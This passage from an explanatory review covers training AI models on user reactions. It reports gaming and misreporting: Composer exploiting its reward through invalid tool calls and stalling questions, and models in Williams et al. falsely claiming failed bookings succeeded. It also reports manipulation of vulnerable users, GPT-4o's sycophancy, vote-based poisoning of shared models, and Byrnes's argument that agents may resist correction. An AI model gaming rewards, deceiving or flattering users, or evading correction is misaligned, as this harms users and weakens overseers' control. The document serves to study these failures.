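$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model should therefore make a suggestion only if it is at least 25% likely to succeed. The real formula also accounts for the suggestion's length and whether it leads to edits elsewhere in the code. The theory requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor releases a new version and collects reactions to it within about two hours.

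The model trained this way, which C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) dates to September 2025, made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) with fewer interruptions. That is an improvement, although an accepted suggestion can still contain a mistake that the programmer notices later.

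The second system trains Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle that collects users' responses, converts them into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. This can produce a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, which dates the description to March 2026, gives two examples of the signals used, which are whether the user keeps an edit and whether they send a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor's article doesn't give the full reward formula. In a comparison run with real users, edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-ups were 3.13% less frequent.

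The article also describes two ways Composer exploited the reward. At first, the system discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command for reading a file. Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward again.

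Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users than in a simulated test, and that a reward which truly captures what users want can only improve the model. But the designer still has to find such a reward. For example, an edit may stay in the code because it is good or because nobody has checked it, so its staying there doesn't always show that users want it.

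Cursor also used a method closely related to the hindsight policy to train Composer 2.5, which TechTalks covered in *How Cursor’s Composer 2.5 uses self-distillation to beat the frontier LLMs* (May 2026). The training system inserts a hint at the point where the model went wrong, then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the hint lists the available tools. In *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor describes constructing these hints itself and doesn't mention taking them from users' messages. Cursor also doesn't say there whether the model learned from users' reactions in other ways.

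Less is known about GitHub Copilot, another widely used programming assistant. GitHub reports using reinforcement learning for the model that suggests edits, and *The road to better completions* describes using it for the model that completes code. The reward could come from users' reactions, but it could also come from tests or another model. In 2022, an outside programmer analysed a filter that an older version of Copilot used to hide suggestions scoring below 15%. Jackson and colleagues say it is unknown what the filter was trained to predict, but they guess that it was how likely users were to accept a suggestion.

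*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, from the open-source project RLinf, describes a modified programming assistant that learns from accepted and rejected completions. What counts as a rejection depends partly on a time limit. If the programmer doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, the system records a rejection, even if the programmer was still reading the suggestion.

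## Agents that influence the reactions they are trained on (2020–2026)

The methods described so far treat people's reactions as evidence of what they want, but the agent's actions also influence those reactions. The agent can therefore raise its reward by changing how people react instead of serving them better. Cursor's Composer did something similar when it asked questions instead of writing code that might be penalized. A chatbot has more ways to do this, such as flattering people, hiding its mistakes or persuading them to want something else.

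### When approval and satisfaction come apart

Suppose people ask a chatbot to comment on their business plans, and a user counts as satisfied if they are still glad of the answer after trying the plan. A useful answer, which points out a plan's flaws, satisfies 60% of users and gets a thumbs-up from 60%. A flattering answer satisfies only 40% but gets a thumbs-up from 80%. If a thumbs-up counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the average rewards are 0.6 for the useful answer and 0.8 for the flattering one. The trained chatbot therefore gives the flattering answer, and the share of satisfied users falls from 60% to 40%.

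Random mistakes in people's feedback can't explain these figures. Let $p$ be the share of satisfied users who give a thumbs-up and $q$ the share of dissatisfied users who do. If these shares were the same for both answers, we would have

$$0.6p + 0.4q = 0.6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4p + 0.6q = 0.8$$

The only solution is $p = 0.2$ and $q = 1.2$, but a share can't exceed 1. So the answer must affect the thumbs-up in some way other than through satisfaction, which breaks the conditional independence that interaction-grounded learning relies on.

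In the simplest explanation, satisfied users always approve. Dissatisfied users never approve of the useful answer, but two thirds of them approve of the flattering one. A thumbs-up always indicates satisfaction after the useful answer, but only half the time after the flattering one. A reward decoder calibrated on useful answers would count every thumbs-up as satisfaction, and more thumbs-up data would only make training more likely to settle on the wrong choice.

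Counting only thumbs-downs wouldn't help. Even if every dissatisfied user gave a thumbs-down and nobody else did, the flattering answer would still get half as many.

### Learning a reward without steering it

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can steer what it learns about its own reward. "Online" means that the agent learns the reward while pursuing it, like an assistant that keeps learning from its users. In their example, a child asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 points and success as a doctor 1, because they assume banking is easier.

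Let $h$ be the complete record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process $\rho$ uses this record to give each possible reward function $R$ a probability, $P(R \mid h, \rho)$. An agent that wants to do well by whatever reward it ends up with chooses its policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R(h)$$

It can do this by performing better on a given reward, which is what people want. But it can also act so that $\rho$ settles on a reward that is easier to earn.

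Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that limit this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy doesn't change the average reward function that it will learn, so that

$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi) \sum_R P(R \mid h, \rho)\, R$$

is the same for every $\pi$, at every stage of the interaction. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward depends only on the environment $\mu$, which the agent can find out about:

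$$P(R \mid h, \rho) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

Which conditions hold for the child depends on the parents:

- If the parents are sure to agree, and the child doesn't know on which career, asking either of them only reveals a fact. The process is uninfluenceable.
- If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other, the choice of parent doesn't affect the chances. The process is unriggable, but the child can still influence it, since the choice of parent decides the outcome whenever they disagree.
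- If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing a career. The process is riggable.

An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward for white winning with the reward for black winning. Each reward still has a 50% chance of being used, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because it is then rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

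With a riggable learning process, an agent may even choose an action that scores worse under every reward it is considering. If asking the mother loses the child 1 point, the child still asks her, because 9 points for becoming a banker is more than 1 point for becoming a doctor. But asking the father would have scored 1 point more under either reward.

The proposed solution is to define the reward by what the agent would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy. Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent told to maximise the reward that somebody will write in a message and put in an envelope in an hour. The agent can write its own message, but it gains nothing by doing so if it is told instead to maximise the reward somebody would have written if the agent had never been switched on.

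The test used a simulated robot on a small grid, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. The robot lost 0.1 points for each step, and the father stood closer than the mother. The default policy was to ask the mother, so her answer counted as correct. The table compares an ordinary agent with one that used the counterfactual definition.

| Parents' answers | Reward the ordinary agent expects | Its true reward | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
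|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree, on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

In the third row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it could already predict, because its reward changes only once it has asked. In the last row, it avoids asking and takes the money, because it counts the money as half right as long as nobody has told it "doctor".

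Armstrong and colleagues expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so these guarantees require designers to settle a great deal in advance. Designers would even have to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine. A chatbot would have to estimate what a user would have approved of after seeing a standard answer that they were never shown. The condition excludes good influence as well as bad. If an assistant gives somebody a sound reason to change their goal, an uninfluenceable process can't count that change.

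### Language models trained on simulated users

Gridworld agents can only steer their reward in ways that the designer built in. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models would discover ways to do so on their own. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained for safety, and had it talk to simulated users who rated the conversations. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings instead of comparisons between two answers to the same request. After each round of training, they collected new ratings for the updated model.

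The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble, with 128,000 different openings in total:

| Conversation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|
| A user is tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and wants support | Encourage the user |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Say that the booking succeeded, or talk the user out of the trip |
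| A user is undecided about trying something harmful | Leave out the drawbacks and nudge the user towards it |
| A user asks a political question that reveals an opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The researchers prompted other language models to play the users and reward this kind of behaviour. The model still learned it, even though it initially behaved well in nearly all of these conversations and explored only through random variation in its answers. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The same happened with Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

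Most real users wouldn't approve of an assistant that encouraged them to take drugs, so in a further experiment on the first kind of conversation, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement and the others gave sensible feedback. When the susceptible users were only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them from background information about their character. It encouraged only them and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

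A made-up example shows why targeting susceptible users can increase reward and why it is hard to notice. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible. Good advice gets a thumbs-up from 70% of ordinary users and 30% of susceptible ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. Giving everyone good advice produces an average reward of 0.692, and encouraging everyone produces only 0.116, so a model that can't tell users apart should behave well. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving everyone else good advice produces 0.704. The average barely changes, although the model is now harming the most vulnerable users.

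Paid raters are less exposed to this, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answer. Learning from users' own reactions removes that protection. Methods such as RLHI give the model a summary of each user so that it can adapt to preferences such as a liking for short answers, but the summary could also help it learn which users are easy to flatter.

### Why the safeguards worked poorly

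Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the behaviour by mixing standard safety data into each round of training. This reduced the harm only slightly in the conversations about temptation, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

Then they had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and remove it from the training data if the assistant had behaved harmfully. They tried several versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant learned instead to discourage users from booking, for instance by bringing up the weather at their destination, which is harder to recognise as manipulation. In the temptation and politics conversations, the filter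 caught most of the openly harmful answers, but the assistant could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

Public tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after training, even when all users rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not change. These tests don't include the cues about a user's character that triggered the harmful behaviour.

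The researchers also let one trained model write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training hadn't included written reasoning. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, so this is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate. But the result does suggest that reading the reasoning won't reliably expose the problem.

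The experiments show that these training methods can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues considered a test on real people too costly and possibly unethical. They admit that the conversations with undecided users were unrealistic, because simulated users who did the harmful thing enjoyed it and then rated the assistant more highly. They also cite a lower-stakes study by Wen and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning from human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

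### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Six months after that paper appeared, OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

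OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for the model's sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which cover such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI wrote that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

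The relative weights matter because a large advantage on one signal can outweigh a small advantage on another. In the business plan example, the flattering answer scores 0.2 higher on approval. If the useful answer scores 0.05 higher on a second signal, training on a weighted average of the two favors the flattering answer once approval has more than a fifth of the weight.

OpenAI's account doesn't show how much of the change came from the thumbs-up data, because it omits the effect of removing that data alone. The company still considers the signal often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, considered including any thumbs-up data risky.

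The tests before release had a related weakness. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used it. These users liked the model, but it had learned, in part, to win such approval. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It has since said it will add such a test and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release.

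In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". People rate an answer when they read it, often long before they find out whether the advice was good.

### Measuring flattery since then

Sycophancy predates this update. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes earlier work by Perez and colleagues, who found that larger models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. It also mentions that Moore and colleagues found high rates of sycophantic messages in chat logs from people who had suffered psychological harm.

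Newer studies separate several kinds of sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) measures flattery and agreement separately, because a model can praise somebody warmly while telling them they are wrong. It tracks both across models by release date, using 60 opening messages, two for each of 30 tasks, with the user leaning a different way in each. Claude Sonnet 4 rates the answers on two scales from 1 to 9, and a 5 for flattery means the answer neither criticizes nor flatters. The study applies the same scales to people's conversations with GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.2.

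*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes that people's preferences cause sycophancy. It tests models at different stages of training, measuring how often they give up a correct answer when the user objects, how often they repeat the user's opinions, and how far they go to protect the user's self-image. If much of the sycophancy comes from other stages of training, leaving out thumbs-up data won't remove it.

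Many of these measurements depend on a language model's judgement. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) object in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy has not tested how people perceive the answers. A model's flattery score could fall while users feel just as flattered. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines how users evaluate sycophantic AI in everyday tasks.

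### Users who steer a shared model

A user can also influence the model and, through it, other users. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed that one user with no special access could plant false claims or unsafe coding habits in a shared model, using only ordinary requests and votes on the answers.

In these experiments, the success of such an attempt depended mainly on the number of malicious votes and much less on their share of the total, so even the votes of thousands of honest users may not prevent it. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this is because honest votes mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract the malicious ones. General test scores stayed about the same, so they wouldn't have revealed the change.

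The effect was strongest when the model had to choose between two given answers. Its free-form answers rarely contained invented facts but often contained insecure code. The experiments used small open models, and commercial systems may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. Still, developers can't assume that averaging feedback over many users makes it safe. A better decoder for satisfaction wouldn't solve this problem, because people who vote strategically aren't reporting their satisfaction.

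### Rewards from experience

Flattery works partly because people judge an answer before they know its consequences. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that agents should learn from those consequences instead. They expect human-written data to run short, and they think agents that depend on experts' judgements can't discover strategies the experts don't appreciate.

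They propose using grounded rewards instead, which come from the agent's environment. A health assistant could use a person's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor could use exam results. People can also supply grounded rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can report whether it was tasty, which is better evidence than an expert's opinion of the recipe. In the business plan example, flattery would help the agent much less if users judged the plan after trying it.

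No single measurement captures everything a user wants, so Silver and Sutton propose a reward function that adapts to the user. In a simple version, it could be a weighted sum

$$r = w_1 g_1 + w_2 g_2 + \dots + w_n g_n$$

where each $g$ is a measurement, such as hours of sleep or steps walked. A user who asks to get fitter would get weights suited to that goal. The user's later feedback, such as how satisfied they are, would then adjust the weights. The system thus optimises the user's feedback at the top level and the measurements below it, and a little feedback can guide a lot of learning.

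Silver and Sutton see this as a safety advantage, because people could correct a bad reward step by step. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use up the Earth's resources, signs of human concern would change its reward before it went too far. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

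### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that such agents could become extremely capable but disagrees that this kind of reward would make them safe. An agent rewarded for the steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, or force its owner to exercise. If the reward also includes the owner's feedback, the agent can force the owner to give good feedback. If it also accounts for signs of distress, the agent has a reason to suppress those signs.

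According to Byrnes, adjusting the weights doesn't solve this, however cleverly it is done, if every available combination of measurements leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

Letting users adjust the reward also gives the agent a reason to interfere, either by stopping the user from changing its weights, if it judges every plan by the current ones, or by manipulating the user's future feedback, if it pursues that instead. Armstrong and colleagues' conditions are meant to exclude such manipulation, but Silver and Sutton want users to modify the reward while the agent is running, which almost always makes a learning process riggable.

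Their best answer is that people can correct mistakes as they appear. Byrnes accepts that this works now and expects it to keep working for some time. For example, developers who notice a boat circling in a lagoon can change the reward and retrain the agent. But an agent that plans well enough will foresee the correction and try to avoid it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can stop it.

Sutton replied to the essay on the social network X, and readers raised other objections in the comments below the essay. One suggested that developers may have to stop systems from gaming their rewards anyway before they can build extremely capable ones. Another pointed out that reinforcement learning may produce a collection of habits and aversions instead of an agent that deliberately seeks reward. Byrnes answered that the danger is the same whether or not the agent thinks about its reward. He also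 doesn't expect every agent to tamper directly with its reward signal, since people can understand how an addictive drug works and avoid it for that reason.

The experiments by Williams and colleagues support the first part of this argument, since their models learned to manipulate the source of their reward. The experiments didn't test whether an agent would resist correction. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. Byrnes's more serious predictions concern future agents that learn almost everything through reinforcement and plan far ahead. Byrnes supports these predictions by reasoning about how such agents would work, and treats the friendliness of existing language models as mildly encouraging evidence about those models.

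Making agents short-sighted would limit long-term scheming, just as it limited the damage from positive cycles. But it would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want, and it would not prevent flattery, which can work within a single answer.

In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes traces much of the problem to rewards that depend only on what an agent visibly does. Punishing an agent for lying then amounts to punishing it for getting caught. Users of the simulated booking assistant, for example, punished it for mentioning an error but couldn't see the errors it concealed. Byrnes thinks human social instincts partly avoid this problem, since people can feel proud or ashamed of things nobody else will ever discover. A comparable reward for an AI would have to depend on what happens inside it, and Byrnes doesn't yet know how to design one.
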